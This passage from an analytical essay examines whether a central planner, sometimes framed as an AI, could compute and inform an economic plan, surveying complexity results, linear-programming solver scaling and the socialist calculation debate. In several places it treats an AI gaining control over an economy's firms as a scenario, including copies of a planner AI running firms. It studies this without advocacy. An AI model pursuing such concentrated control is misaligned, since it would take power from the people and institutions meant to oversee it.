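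The refutation of the ETH does not refute this hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than log n, and ETH for PPAD already allows for savings of that size, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. But a 3-SAT algorithm with an exponent of n^0.99 would refute the hypothesis, because a computer can restate the end-of-the-line problem as a 3-SAT formula of about the same size. Stearns and Hunt conjectured in 1990 essentially that no such algorithm exists, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) still find this plausible in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Their paper shows that many lower bounds that relied on the ETH hold under this conjecture with slightly smaller exponents.

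Some of Rubinstein's other results don't need any such hypothesis. For example, in games with many players, any method that can only look up payoffs one at a time needs a number of look-ups that grows exponentially with the number of players, even if it is allowed to leave a small fraction of them dissatisfied.

Much looser requirements don't remove the difficulty. Suppose a player counts as satisfied unless it could gain more than 90% of the range of payoffs by switching, and up to 90% of the players may be dissatisfied. Deng and colleagues prove, assuming ETH for PPAD, that some games with a fixed number of players are still too hard for any polynomial-time method.

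Sparsity helps with planning plants and deliveries, but it isn't enough to make equilibria easy to find. OpenAI has announced a proof of the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) describes as a claim about circuits in which a small share of the gates may fail. Earlier work showed that if the conjecture is true, finding strategies that leave nearly all players nearly satisfied is PPAD-hard, even when each player has two options and interacts with only three others.

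Finding market prices raises the same difficulty. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies buyers with fixed budgets who get less extra value from each good as they buy more of it. Finding prices at which supply and demand for every good match to within any fixed margin below one eleventh (about 9%) of the supply is PPAD-complete. The proof builds a logic circuit out of a market. Each variable becomes a good with a high price for 1 and a low price for 0, and small groups of buyers act as the gates. The problem is easy if the value of each extra unit stays constant, or if a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for another.

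Deligkas and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can clear a market in practice unless PPAD equals P. That goes too far if they mean actual markets, because nobody has shown that those resemble the circuits in their proof. A planner that directs the economy may also not need market-clearing prices. If it knew the buyers' values in this model, it could use linear programming to find the division of goods with the highest total value. Finding prices is harder because each buyer's purchases must also fit a fixed budget.

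### Teams, learning and minimal rationality

Three other results from 2026 change the assumptions about what players want or how they choose.

*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) considers two opposing teams whose members share a goal but can't coordinate perfectly, like partners at bridge. With one player on each side, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. With two on each side, the problem is PPAD-complete, at least if the required precision increases with the size of the game. It isn't known whether the problem is also hard at a fixed precision. If teammates could coordinate every choice, each team would act as a single player, and an equilibrium could again be found in polynomial time. So good internal communication would help a planner compete against its rivals as well as run its own firms.

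One could object that firms learn their way towards equilibria instead of calculating them. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) described a game in which no learning rule converges to the equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that this result depends on unusual numerical coincidences in the game and on a strict definition of convergence. Convergent rules exist for games without such coincidences. One is to move straight towards a particular equilibrium, but a player would have to find that equilibrium before taking the first step. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that P equals PPAD if some rule always converges and each of its steps is easy to calculate. They give reasons to think that the usual methods of proof won't settle the conjecture.

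Learning can still work well in particular cases. *The Complexity of Coordination* reports that simple agents reached equilibrium in reasonable time on a scale-free network, in which a few members have very many links.

*Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a much weaker condition than equilibrium. Suppose many firms have ten options each and don't randomise. Deciding whether they can all avoid their worst option, given what the others do, is NP-complete. If one firm in ten may pick its worst option, a suitable combination is easy to find, because choosing at random achieves this on average. Guaranteeing that more than a tenth of the firms pick their best option is NP-hard. So a planner could face an intractable problem if it wanted every firm to have at least a minimally sensible role, but not if it could accept a few badly placed firms.

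Results about equilibrium have limited bearing on whether a planner could control firms. A planner whose firms obey it doesn't need a plan that every firm would choose for itself. A planner that steers independent firms would like to predict their responses, but those firms may not be in equilibrium. As Rubinstein observes, if a specially designed central algorithm can't find an equilibrium, selfish agents acting separately are even less likely to reach one. The planner might do better to watch what the firms do and adjust its targets.

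### How much information the planner needs

Even if the planner had unlimited computing power and every firm reported truthfully, which real firms may not do, the planner would still have to learn what each firm could do with each combination of resources.

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any procedure for dividing L indivisible items between two firms so as to maximise their total value must reveal at least a price for each of the 2^L − 1 possible bundles. For 20 machines that is about a million prices, and for 50 it is about 10^15. The number is so large because the bundles' values need not follow any pattern. A pasteuriser may be worthless without a bottling line, and a third machine may make both redundant. Any bundle might be exceptionally valuable, so the planner has to rule out every other division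 to be sure that one is the best.

Approximation doesn't always reduce the communication needed. *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Lindahl Prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2003, an earlier draft) shows that exponential communication is needed to guarantee a larger share of the possible value than selling everything as one bundle does. With two firms, selling the bundle guarantees only half of that value. Finding the best division takes exponential communication even when each extra item is worth less to a firm the more it already has.

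Unlike the hardness results for planning, this bound would hold even if P equalled NP. But it applies to every procedure, including a market, so it doesn't favour markets over planners. It also covers firms whose values are arbitrary, and no real firm keeps a list of 10^15 values. A firm estimates what machines are worth from its orders, costs and production methods. If it can express those estimates as a short rule or program, it can send that to the planner instead of the full list. The planner's communication problem is then manageable, though its computing problem is still hard. Nisan and Segal's theorem does not address how much of a firm's knowledge anyone can write down.

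### AIs that model other AIs

Robson and Tosi object that a planning AI would have to model how the other AIs model one another. In the dairy example, these predictions settle quickly, so the planner would not have to continue the chain forever. A dairy that expects its rival to produce nothing would produce 60. The best reply to 60 is 30, the best reply to 30 is 45, and the next two replies are 37.5 and 41.25. Each further level halves the distance from 40, so after ten levels the answer is within 0.1 of 40.

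In other games, the best replies never settle and instead cycle forever. A Nash equilibrium still ends the regress, because each player's strategy is already a best reply to the others' strategies. The PPAD results suggest that finding one may be very slow, but the calculation is finite. Robson and Tosi are therefore right that mutual modelling can take a lot of computation, but they go too far in calling it impossible.

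An AI may also not need to model the others individually. In *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, Liu (2026) analyses games in which each player cares only about how many others make each choice, as a commuter cares how many cars are on the road but not who drives them. With a fixed number of options, polynomial-time methods can find an equilibrium in which no player can gain more than about 1/√n of the payoff range by switching, where n is the number of players. For a million players, that is 0.1%. Liu shows that reducing this possible gain to 1/n takes more than polynomial time, even with only three options, again assuming ETH for PPAD. Many markets are roughly like these games, since a dairy usually cares more about the total supply of milk than about which farm produced it. The approach works less well when a few large AIs each have a big influence.

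Robson and Tosi make an exception for a world in which nearly all citizens let their AIs "sync in multifarious ways". This covers the most important case for takeover, where the AIs running the firms are copies of the planner or share their information with it. The planner could then ask a copy what it intended to do instead of predicting it. Independent AIs that hid their intentions would still be a serious obstacle.

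### What markets compute

The hardness results would favour markets over planners only if markets found the optima that planners can't. In *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005), the economist Robert Axtell argues that the traditional picture of a market, in which an imaginary auctioneer calculates prices that balance supply and demand for everything, is computationally implausible. He proposes a picture in which small groups of people trade on whatever terms they can agree.

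In an earlier version of the paper, Axtell (1999) proves that repeated trade between pairs reaches a Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The number of trades is proportional to A × N², for A traders and N goods, so the process takes polynomial time. That is still far too long for the world economy. With 100 million firms, 12 million products and a proportionality constant of 1, each firm would need about 10^14 trades, which would take millions of years at one trade a second. Real firms deal in far fewer goods, but tastes and technology change long before all the useful trades have happened.

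Pareto optimality is also a weak guarantee. An economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto-optimal, because giving anything to anyone else would make the owner worse off. In Axtell's decentralised markets, the same good can sell at different prices, and trading changes the distribution of wealth. The final allocation may lie outside the core, so some group could have done better by trading only among themselves. Axtell's theorem also covers only the exchange of existing goods, so it doesn't show that firms in a market will build the right plants, a choice that fixed costs make hard to plan.

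Ghosal and Porter point out that Axtell assumes each group of bargainers has a lot of information. A planner with the same information could simulate the trades on a computer and reach an equally good allocation, so bilateral exchange gives markets no advantage in computing power. But the planner would first have to find out what each trader wants, which the traders already know.

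## Calculations of how large a plan computers can solve

Fixed costs and indivisible plants make planning NP-hard. If the planner can ignore them and has all the data it needs, its problem is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. That can still be far too long, so the size of the plan and the speed of real computers matter. Computing a detailed national plan would take between 17 minutes and three billion years, depending on which published methods and assumptions are used.

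### Kantorovich's factory problem

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming in the late 1930s, after a plywood trust asked for help dividing work among its machines. The example below follows one in a booklet he published in 1939. A workshop makes two metal parts, A and B, and each set needs one of each. The table gives the number of parts each machine can make in a shift if it makes only that part.

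| Machine | Number of machines | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machine | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Turret lathe | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| Automatic lathe | 1 | 30 | 80 |

If every machine makes equal numbers of A and B, the workshop gets about 78 sets a shift. A linear program finds a better plan. Its six variables are the times that each of the three kinds of machine spends on each of the two parts. Its constraints are that no machine works more than one shift and that the totals of A and B are equal. Its objective, the quantity to maximise, is the number of sets. The program is linear because doubling the time spent on a part doubles the output.

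In the best plan, the turret lathes make only A and the automatic lathe makes only B, which gives 60 of A and 80 of B. The milling machines split their time between A and B so that the totals are equal, and the workshop makes 86⅔ sets, about 11% more from the same machines.

The solution also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much the objective would rise if the planner had slightly more of it. Extra time on a turret lathe is worth 13⅓ sets a shift, on the automatic lathe 26⅔, and on a milling machine 6⅔. The parts have shadow prices too, two-thirds of a set for A and one-third for B. A turret lathe therefore produces parts worth 13⅓ sets a shift when making A but only 10 when making B, so its operator can choose correctly without seeing the rest of the plan. But a milling machine produces the same value with either part, so its operator can't tell from prices alone how to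 split the time.

Kantorovich avoided having to value each product by fixing the proportions in advance, here one A for every B. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012) objects that somebody still has to choose the proportions. For a whole economy, that means millions of judgements about goods such as towels and diapers, and people will disagree about them. This is a serious problem for a democratic planner. It would be a smaller one for an AI with a narrow goal of its own, such as making as many computers as possible, because most goods would then matter only as inputs and the program would calculate their shadow prices.

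### Shalizi's thousand years

Shalizi's essay contains the best-known calculation of how long a full plan would take to compute. He starts from the economist Alec Nove's 1983 figure of 12 million identifiably different products in the Soviet Union, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe. In 2012, commercial software on a desktop computer could solve a linear program with about that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes it takes one second.

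The plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With 1,000 places, a number Shalizi considers very conservative, there are 12 billion variables. Under the best guarantee he cites for linear programming, the solving time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. Multiplying the variables by 1,000 therefore multiplies the time by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, so a calculation that took one second would take roughly 1,000 years.

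Accepting a slightly worse plan hardly reduces the computing time, because the guaranteed limit on that time depends on the permitted error only through its logarithm. Calculating only the prices and letting firms do the rest doesn't help either, because no known method finds the prices faster than the full plan can be found. Shalizi concludes that if computing speed kept doubling at its historical rate, computers would need another half century to become the required 30 billion times faster.

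*Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time* (Cohen, Lee and Song, 2018) later improved the guarantee by reducing the exponent to about 2.37, which was then the exponent for multiplying two large matrices. With that exponent, Shalizi's one second grows to about five months instead of 1,000 years. Ova makes a similar comparison for 10^10 variables on a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers. The older exponent gives 10^35 operations, which would take about 3 billion years. The newer one gives about 5 × 10^23, which would take about six days.

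Matrix multiplication has become faster still, at least in theory. An OpenAI model found a method with exponent 9/4, which *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a paper in November 2026 claiming that no method can do better, and that a computer has checked only part of the proof. The new method would cut the six days to about three. It doesn't bring the exponent for linear programming down to 9/4, because the running time that Cohen and colleagues proved has a second term with an exponent of about 2.345.

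These figures are worst-case bounds that leave out constant factors, so they don't predict how long a real solver would take. The omitted factors are enormous for the fastest known ways to multiply matrices. The bounds also allow every variable to appear in every constraint. With 10^10 of each, the table of coefficients would have 10^20 entries and fill about 800 million terabytes. In a real plan nearly all of those entries are zero, because each product uses only a small fraction of the others as inputs.

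The older bound is far too high for Shalizi's own starting point, a problem with 12 million variables. It allows about 6 × 10^24 operations, which would have taken a 2012 desktop roughly two million years, but the software took a few minutes. So there was little reason to expect the power of 3.5 to predict the running time at 12 billion variables.

Shalizi considers whether economic plans might have some special structure that makes them easier to solve. He mostly rejects the idea because everything in an economy is connected, if only through the labour that all production uses. But a few shared resources don't make a problem slow to solve. The professional network LinkedIn solves linear programs that match users with items such as advertising campaigns, each with a limited capacity that all the users share. *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2026) describes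 LinkedIn's solver, which puts a price on each item's capacity, works out every user's best allocation separately at those prices, and then adjusts the prices. In a test with 100 million simulated users, 10,000 items and about a billion possible matches, each round took 0.27 seconds on four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run AI models). Only the prices and a few totals had to pass between the chips. Labour alone is therefore not the obstacle Shalizi suggests, although an economy has far more shared resources than this test.

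### Balancing a plan without optimising it

A planner might not need to optimise. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) defend socialist planning with a simpler calculation. It uses an input-output table, which lists how much of each product goes into making one unit of every other. The planner starts with the final goods that people are to receive and calculates the total output of every product, including what is used up in making other products.

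Suppose each tonne of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, and each unit of electricity takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To deliver 100 tonnes of steel, the planner first adds 50 units of electricity, then the 5 tonnes of steel needed for that electricity, then another 2.5 units of electricity, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals settle at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 units of electricity.

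Cottrell and Cockshott take Nove's figure as roughly 10 million products and assume a supercomputer from the mid-1980s that carries out 200 million instructions a second, with ten instructions for each elementary calculation. They compare three ways to do the sum:

- Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations exactly, takes about n³ calculations for n products. That is 10^21 calculations, or 1.5 million years.
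- Repeated rounds like those in the steel example take n² calculations each. Twenty rounds come to 2 × 10^15 calculations, or about three years.
- If each product has only about 100 direct inputs and the computer skips all the zeros, a round takes 100 × n calculations. Twenty rounds come to 2 × 10^10, or about 17 minutes.

The last method's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of products. Accounting for Shalizi's 1,000 places would raise it to about 12 days on the same 1980s machine, if the number of inputs per product stayed the same. Twenty rounds is a reasonable assumption. If each round's additions are 55% of the previous round's, the error after 20 rounds is below 0.001%, though at 82% it would still be about 2%.

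This calculation is much easier than Shalizi's because it leaves out most of the choices. Each product has a single recipe, so the planner never has to decide which machine should make which part, and the equations don't limit a steel mill's planned output to what it can produce. The calculation finds a plan whose parts fit together rather than the best plan. Coherent control requires no more than that, so this calculation bears more directly than Shalizi's on whether one agent could achieve it. It doesn't cover gathering the data, which Cottrell and Cockshott propose in another work to do with a national network of cheap computers and a spreadsheet for every enterprise.

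### The largest linear programs solved so far

Real optimisation has also become much faster, mainly because the method has changed. A primal-dual method starts with a guess at every quantity and every shadow price. In each round, it increases activities that look worthwhile at the current prices and cuts back the others. It also raises the price of any resource the plan overuses and lowers the price of any it leaves idle. The work per round is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients, and GPUs are very good at this kind of arithmetic.

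Google's solver PDLP works this way. *PDLP* (2025) tests it on eleven very large problems. Running on a single machine, the solver came within 1% of the optimum on eight of them, in under six days each. The standard high-precision method in Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, solved three and ran out of memory on the rest. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), Google uses PDLP to route traffic in its data centres, and it also helps to plan container shipping.

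In January 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues spread the method over several GPUs and tested it on problems with up to 127.5 million variables (*D-PDLP*). By September, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck had solved a problem with 13.6 billion variables, slightly more than Shalizi's hypothetical plan, in 32 minutes (*Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*). The table shows some of their results, which come from different types of GPU.

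| Problem | Variables | GPUs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of 34 goods through warehouses to stores | 13.6 billion | 76 | 32 minutes |
| Lower limit on the length of a tour of 100 million stars | 1.2 billion | 8 | 10 minutes |
| World container shipping | 229 million | 2 | 32 minutes |
| Mediterranean container shipping | 208 million | 2 | 97 minutes |
| Locating heat sources, easy version | 32 million | 8 | 8 hours |
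| Locating heat sources, hard version | 32 million | – | Not solved |

As with integer programs, a problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Two of the synthetic supply problems, with 5 billion and 8 billion variables, each took 1,200 rounds. The easy heat problem took 935,040 rounds, and the solver failed on the harder version, which has the same number of variables and constraints.

The 13.6-billion-variable result is weaker evidence for economic planning than it looks. Deza and colleagues generated the data artificially and gave each good its own factories, warehouses and stores. The number of constraints is exactly what 34 unconnected problems would need, so the goods don't compete for anything, including lorries. In effect, the solver made 34 separate plans of 400 million variables each. The star tour and shipping problems are much more tightly connected, but the largest is about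 a tenth of the size.

Specialised solvers have handled larger problems. Deza and colleagues cite ECLIPSE, a 2020 system for web companies, which handled a linear program with a trillion variables. It did this by slightly altering the objective and exploiting a structure like that of LinkedIn's matching problem. A planner could do the same if its problem had that structure, but nobody has shown that a whole economy's problem does.

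### Planning simulated economies

Two studies simulate a planner at work instead of only solving equations. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) proposes to supply basic goods outside the market, with a plan in physical units such as kilos of rice and hours of electricity. Each day, factories report how their inputs vary with output, and citizens report what they have used and expect to need. The planner recalculates the whole plan every night. It groups citizens into consumption profiles and judges the plan by the good it supplies worst, so a surplus of shoes can't make up for a shortage of food.

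The speed test covered up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, with each good needing between 500 and 2,000 others. An ordinary desktop computer solved every case in under 20 seconds. Even the largest case had less than one two-hundredth of Nove's product count, and the numbers in the tables were made up.

A second experiment followed the plan over time in an invented village with only three goods. When the village invested part of its output, supplies grew exponentially. When Samothrakis made some of the stock vanish at random, villages that invested too little collapsed and never recovered. The experiment shows that a plan with no reserves can fail after a run of bad luck. It provides little evidence about whether a planner could run a real economy, especially since the model assumes that everyone has an interest in cooperating.

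*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner directly with markets. Each simulated world has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms, and is disrupted by attacks such as corrupted data, broken logistics and bureaucratic delay. The planner receives demand data with an average error of about 3%, uses an input-output table to set production, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. A third system, the "meta-market", adds smoother prices and more hedging against shortages. A scoring function combines eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and administrative cost, into a single loss.

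The planner won, with an average loss of 0.110 in the five worlds held back for testing, against 0.313 for the market and 0.270 for the meta-market. It also won under all 25 sets of weights for the eleven failures. A search for attacks that would reverse the result found none, although it ran for only 18 steps for each kind of world.

Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence for planning, and the details of the model support his warning. In a typical world, 41% of the sectors have no firm and no firm can enter them, so the market inevitably leaves many needs unmet. The planner can use the table of production links, but the firms can't see it and don't have to buy inputs according to it. The scoring function counts the planner's entire steel output as available to consumers, including the steel that other industries use up. It also sets the planner's violations of people's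 rights to zero. Despite the paper's title, no system in the test is truly polycentric, which would require several centres that share authority.

Both studies use invented data. They show that the software runs and that the calculations are quick, but they can't show how a planner would do against real firms, because the researchers chose how the factories, consumers and markets behave. A fairer test would give both sides the same production technology and fit the model to a real economy.

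### Places, dates and contingencies

A full plan needs more than one variable for each of Nove's 12 million products. Ova counts the variables as commodities × locations × dates × contingencies, where a contingency is a possible event, such as a port closing, that would change what the planner should do. With 1,000 locations and 365 dates, 12 million products require 4.4 trillion variables, before counting contingencies.

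Transport adds more variables. If any product could travel between any two of the 1,000 places, there would be about a million routes for each product, or 12 trillion variables for a single day. Routes already account for nearly all the variables in the 13.6-billion-variable problem, which covers only 34 goods. However, a planner can leave out most possible routes because they would serve no purpose.

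Contingencies are worse because each event that may or may not happen doubles the number of combinations. Twenty such events give about a million, and no computer could store a separate year's plan for each at this level of detail. A planner can instead make one plan with some reserves, see what happens, and plan again, as Samothrakis's planner does every night. Some decisions, such as how much grain to store, do have to allow for events that may never happen, but for these the planner could compare a few dozen scenarios in much less detail.

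Frequent replanning also helps with data that go out of date. Ova assumes the planner's data become stale after some period but doesn't say how long, and no single figure would fit everything. A shop's milk order is out of date in a day and a breakdown changes a plant's capacity within minutes, while the amount of coke a steel mill needs per tonne of steel may barely change for years. A plan that took six days to calculate would be useless for ordering milk but good enough for steelmaking.

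LinkedIn faces a version of this problem because it solves its programs again every day or week with new data. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an adjustment to the objective that limits how far the solution shifts between runs. An economic planner would need something similar, since a factory can't retool every morning for a 0.01% improvement. The planner would also have to count the time spent collecting and preparing the data, which the 32 minutes reported by Deza and colleagues don't include.

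Computers can probably now do the arithmetic for a linear plan. This is clearest for a plan that only has to balance. With a billion products in each of 1,000 places and 100 inputs for each, 20 rounds take about 2 × 10^15 calculations, which a large computing cluster could finish in seconds or minutes, although the table would fill about a petabyte. An optimal plan with 4.4 trillion variables might need about 25,000 GPUs, fewer than a large AI data centre has, based on scaling up from the 76 mostly old GPUs that solved the problem with 13.6 billion variables. That estimate could be far too low, because it assumes that a tightly connected economy takes no more rounds than 34 separate supply chains, and the unsolved heat problem shows how badly such an assumption can fail. But the planner could stop early and use a plan that was balanced and fairly good. It would be harder to account for the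 fixed costs that a linear plan leaves out and to get a billion accurate recipes.

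## Economic theory of scattered knowledge and false reports

A planner that can solve a linear program still needs numbers to put into it, such as what each plant can make, which inputs it uses and how much each product is worth. The socialist calculation debate, which began in 1920, is about whether anyone could supply these numbers. Participants have often conflated three claims that need different answers. The first is that nobody can work out what machines and materials are worth unless people buy and sell them. The second is that nobody can gather the facts a plan needs, because millions of people each hold a few of them. The third is that some of these facts do not exist until people trade.

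### Mises on values without markets

Ludwig von Mises's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) describes a hypothetical state that owns every factory but lets people swap their rations. If people will exchange one cigar for five cigarettes, the state learns how much they value each. But nobody exchanges machines or steel, so these have no prices. Suppose the state must choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. The two projects use different amounts of cement, steel and labour over many years, and without prices the state cannot add these up and compare the projects' costs.

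In *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) set out the argument that without private ownership of the means of production there is no market for them, without a market there are no prices that reflect scarcity, and without such prices nobody can calculate rationally.

Mises made two concessions that matter for a planner that takes over firms gradually. State-owned businesses in a market economy can calculate costs and profits because they can use the prices around them. A fully socialist economy could also use remembered prices for a time. So a planner would not face the full problem until it owned nearly everything, and even then not immediately.

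The weak step in the chain is the inference that without a market there can be no prices. The shadow prices in Kantorovich's factory put a value on machine time that nobody buys or sells. A planner with a definite goal that knew every recipe and stock could value cement and steel in the same way. Fixed costs would make these values less reliable for large projects such as a dam, but they distort market prices too. Friedrich Hayek, who took up Mises's case, accepted that a single mind with all the data could construct such values, but the difficulty is getting the data.

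### Lange's trial and error

Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, answered that a planner could find the right prices without knowing how goods are made. In his scheme, people buy consumer goods freely, while a planning board sets the prices of inputs. Managers of state plants must take these prices as given, produce as cheaply as they can, and expand until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus. The economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted by Boettke and colleagues, wrote that the board has only to watch the inventories in its warehouses.

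Suppose that at a price of p, factories want 120 − p tonnes of steel and the mills offer p tonnes, so supply equals demand at a price of 60. The board starts at 40 and finds a shortage of 40 tonnes. If it raises the price by a quarter of the shortage each time, the price goes to 50, 55 and 57.5, halving the error at every step. If it raises the price by the whole shortage, the price jumps to 80, which creates a surplus of 40 tonnes and sends the price back to 40, and the cycle repeats forever. Lange later acknowledged that he had assumed the process would converge.

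Lange made that remark in a 1967 essay on computers. He wrote that with a computer he could solve the equations "in less than a second", and he called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age". He argued that wrong guesses inside a computer disturb no one, whereas the swings of a real market cause business cycles and shift income between people. He granted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he would keep the market for those.

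But using a computer gives up the main advantage of the 1936 scheme, which is that trial and error lets each manager use what he knows about his plant without telling the board. To solve the equations directly, the board must first know how supply and demand respond to every price, and Lange does not explain where it would get that information.

Hayek objected to the 1936 scheme on different grounds, which Jacek Kochanowicz summarises in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. To check that each manager had found the cheapest method, somebody would have to compare what he did with what he might have done. Doing this for every plant would take an enormous bureaucracy. It is also unclear why the managers would not cheat.

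### Hayek on the knowledge of time and place

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that nobody has all the relevant information about an economy. If we did, Hayek writes, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". Much of what matters in business is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as an idle machine, spare stock in a warehouse, or a steamer about to sail half empty. These circumstances change daily and are known to the people on the spot.

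Hayek thought a central authority could not receive this knowledge as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices avoid this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it.

The point about statistics is much weaker today, because a modern database can record the location and condition of every pallet, so a planner no longer needs to lump pallets together. The database would still lack whatever nobody recorded, including tacit knowledge, which people use but can't readily write down. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a borrower asks for more time, but could not list the cues she noticed.

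The same essay concedes that tacit knowledge is sometimes within reach. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea famous, used driving as an example of a skill that studying theory could not replace, and there are now good self-driving cars. Cosmos Institute replies that driving is mostly perception and movement, whereas the bank manager uses years of experience in her town to interpret another person's intentions. Her skill may therefore be harder to copy, but a bank might not need her understanding to predict defaults, just as self-driving systems did not need a driver's understanding of driving.

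Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". His conclusion is a strong argument against direction but not against steering, because steering leaves those decisions to the manager.

### Knowledge that trading creates

Better data collection cannot capture facts that do not exist yet. Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Sony Walkman. Sony repeatedly found no demand in its surveys for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder, Akio Morita, launched the Walkman in 1979 over his colleagues' objections. People came to want it partly because it existed, so a planner could not have found that demand in any data from 1978.

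The example supports markets less than it seems to, because Morita was near the top of a large hierarchy and overruled it. The market's contribution was a public that was free to refuse the product. A planner could also test an odd product by selling a small batch and seeing who buys it.

Replacing the many people with odd hunches of their own would be harder. If Sony had turned the Walkman down, another company could have tried it without Sony's permission, but a single planner that rejected an idea would tend to reject it everywhere. The planner could set money aside for projects it expected to fail, as venture capitalists do, but it would still choose which ones. Innovation would probably be slower, which would hurt a planner competing with independent firms more than one that had already absorbed them.

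Cosmos Institute also retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays five dollars for a toy, then realizes it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have made in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not noticed what she could do with them. A planner could make the same mistake, but computers may well be better than people at searching for useful combinations of known things.

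### How few numbers a price system needs

Hayek admired how little each person needs to know in a market, and economists later turned this observation into a theorem. It concerns the message space, the set of possible messages that would let everyone confirm that an allocation is good. Suppose 100 people trade milk for grain. The message can consist of 100 numbers, which are one price and the amounts of milk that 99 of them buy or sell. The last person's amount follows from the rest, and the price determines how much grain changes hands. Each person checks privately that her trade is the best she can do at that price. A full description of everyone's preferences would take far more numbers.

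Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter (1974), Leonid Hurwicz (1977) and James Jordan (1982) proved that no other system can work with fewer numbers than competitive prices, and that only competitive prices reach this minimum. Ova lists the conditions. Preferences and production must be convex, which rules out fixed costs and indivisible plants. There must be no externalities, such as pollution that harms people outside the trade. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal and leave nobody worse off than if they had refused to trade, and each person must respond using only her own information. Without convexity, the saving in numbers can disappear, as in Nisan and Segal's case of indivisible machines, where a firm may need a price for every bundle.

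The theorem's count includes only the numbers in the final message, not the rounds of haggling before it, and the theorem assumes that people respond honestly. Using the fewest numbers is a big advantage only when numbers are expensive to send, as they were in the age of the telegram. A planner today could receive millions of numbers a day from each firm. The theorem also doesn't depend on who owns the firms, so one owner of them all could use the same 100 numbers.

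### Why buyers and sellers misstate their values

Suppose one dairy has a spare bottling machine that another might want. Each values it at somewhere between £0 and £100,000, with all amounts equally likely, and knows only its own valuation. The machine should change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller. A planner asks both dairies for their valuations and, if the buyer reports the higher figure, orders a sale at the price halfway between the two.

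If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the machine at £40,000 can expect to gain £9,000 by telling the truth and £12,000 by stating £60,000. She loses some sales but gets more for the rest. The buyer has the same reason to understate. In the standard solution, where each allows for the other's exaggeration, they trade only if the buyer values the machine at least £25,000 more than the seller does. A seller at £40,000 and a buyer at £60,000 therefore fail to trade and lose the £20,000 gain. Misstating values lowers the average gain per meeting from about £16,700 to £14,100.

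Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can achieve every worthwhile trade when either side might value the item more, both sides may walk away and no outsider puts in money. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, and for these numbers the halfway rule keeps it as small as any rule can.

Ova uses this theorem to support the claim that a planner cannot learn true costs without prices. But the theorem applies to markets too, since the halfway rule is much like ordinary haggling. A planner that owns both dairies is in a better position because it can break both of the theorem's conditions. First, it can charge the buyer the seller's stated figure and pay the seller the buyer's stated figure. Neither can then change their own price by lying, so neither gains by it. The planner has to add about £16,700 per meeting on average, but this money mostly moves between its own firms,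 and it loses only what the managers keep as bonuses. Second, it can forbid the buyer and seller to walk away. Some rules then achieve every worthwhile trade with no subsidy, provided the planner knows how likely each value is.

Ova is right on the more general point that managers will exaggerate if they can get more resources simply by asking, and that the planner will then learn nothing from their requests. A planner that prevents this by making managers give something up when they ask for more has reintroduced something like a price.

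### A claim that the problem is undecidable

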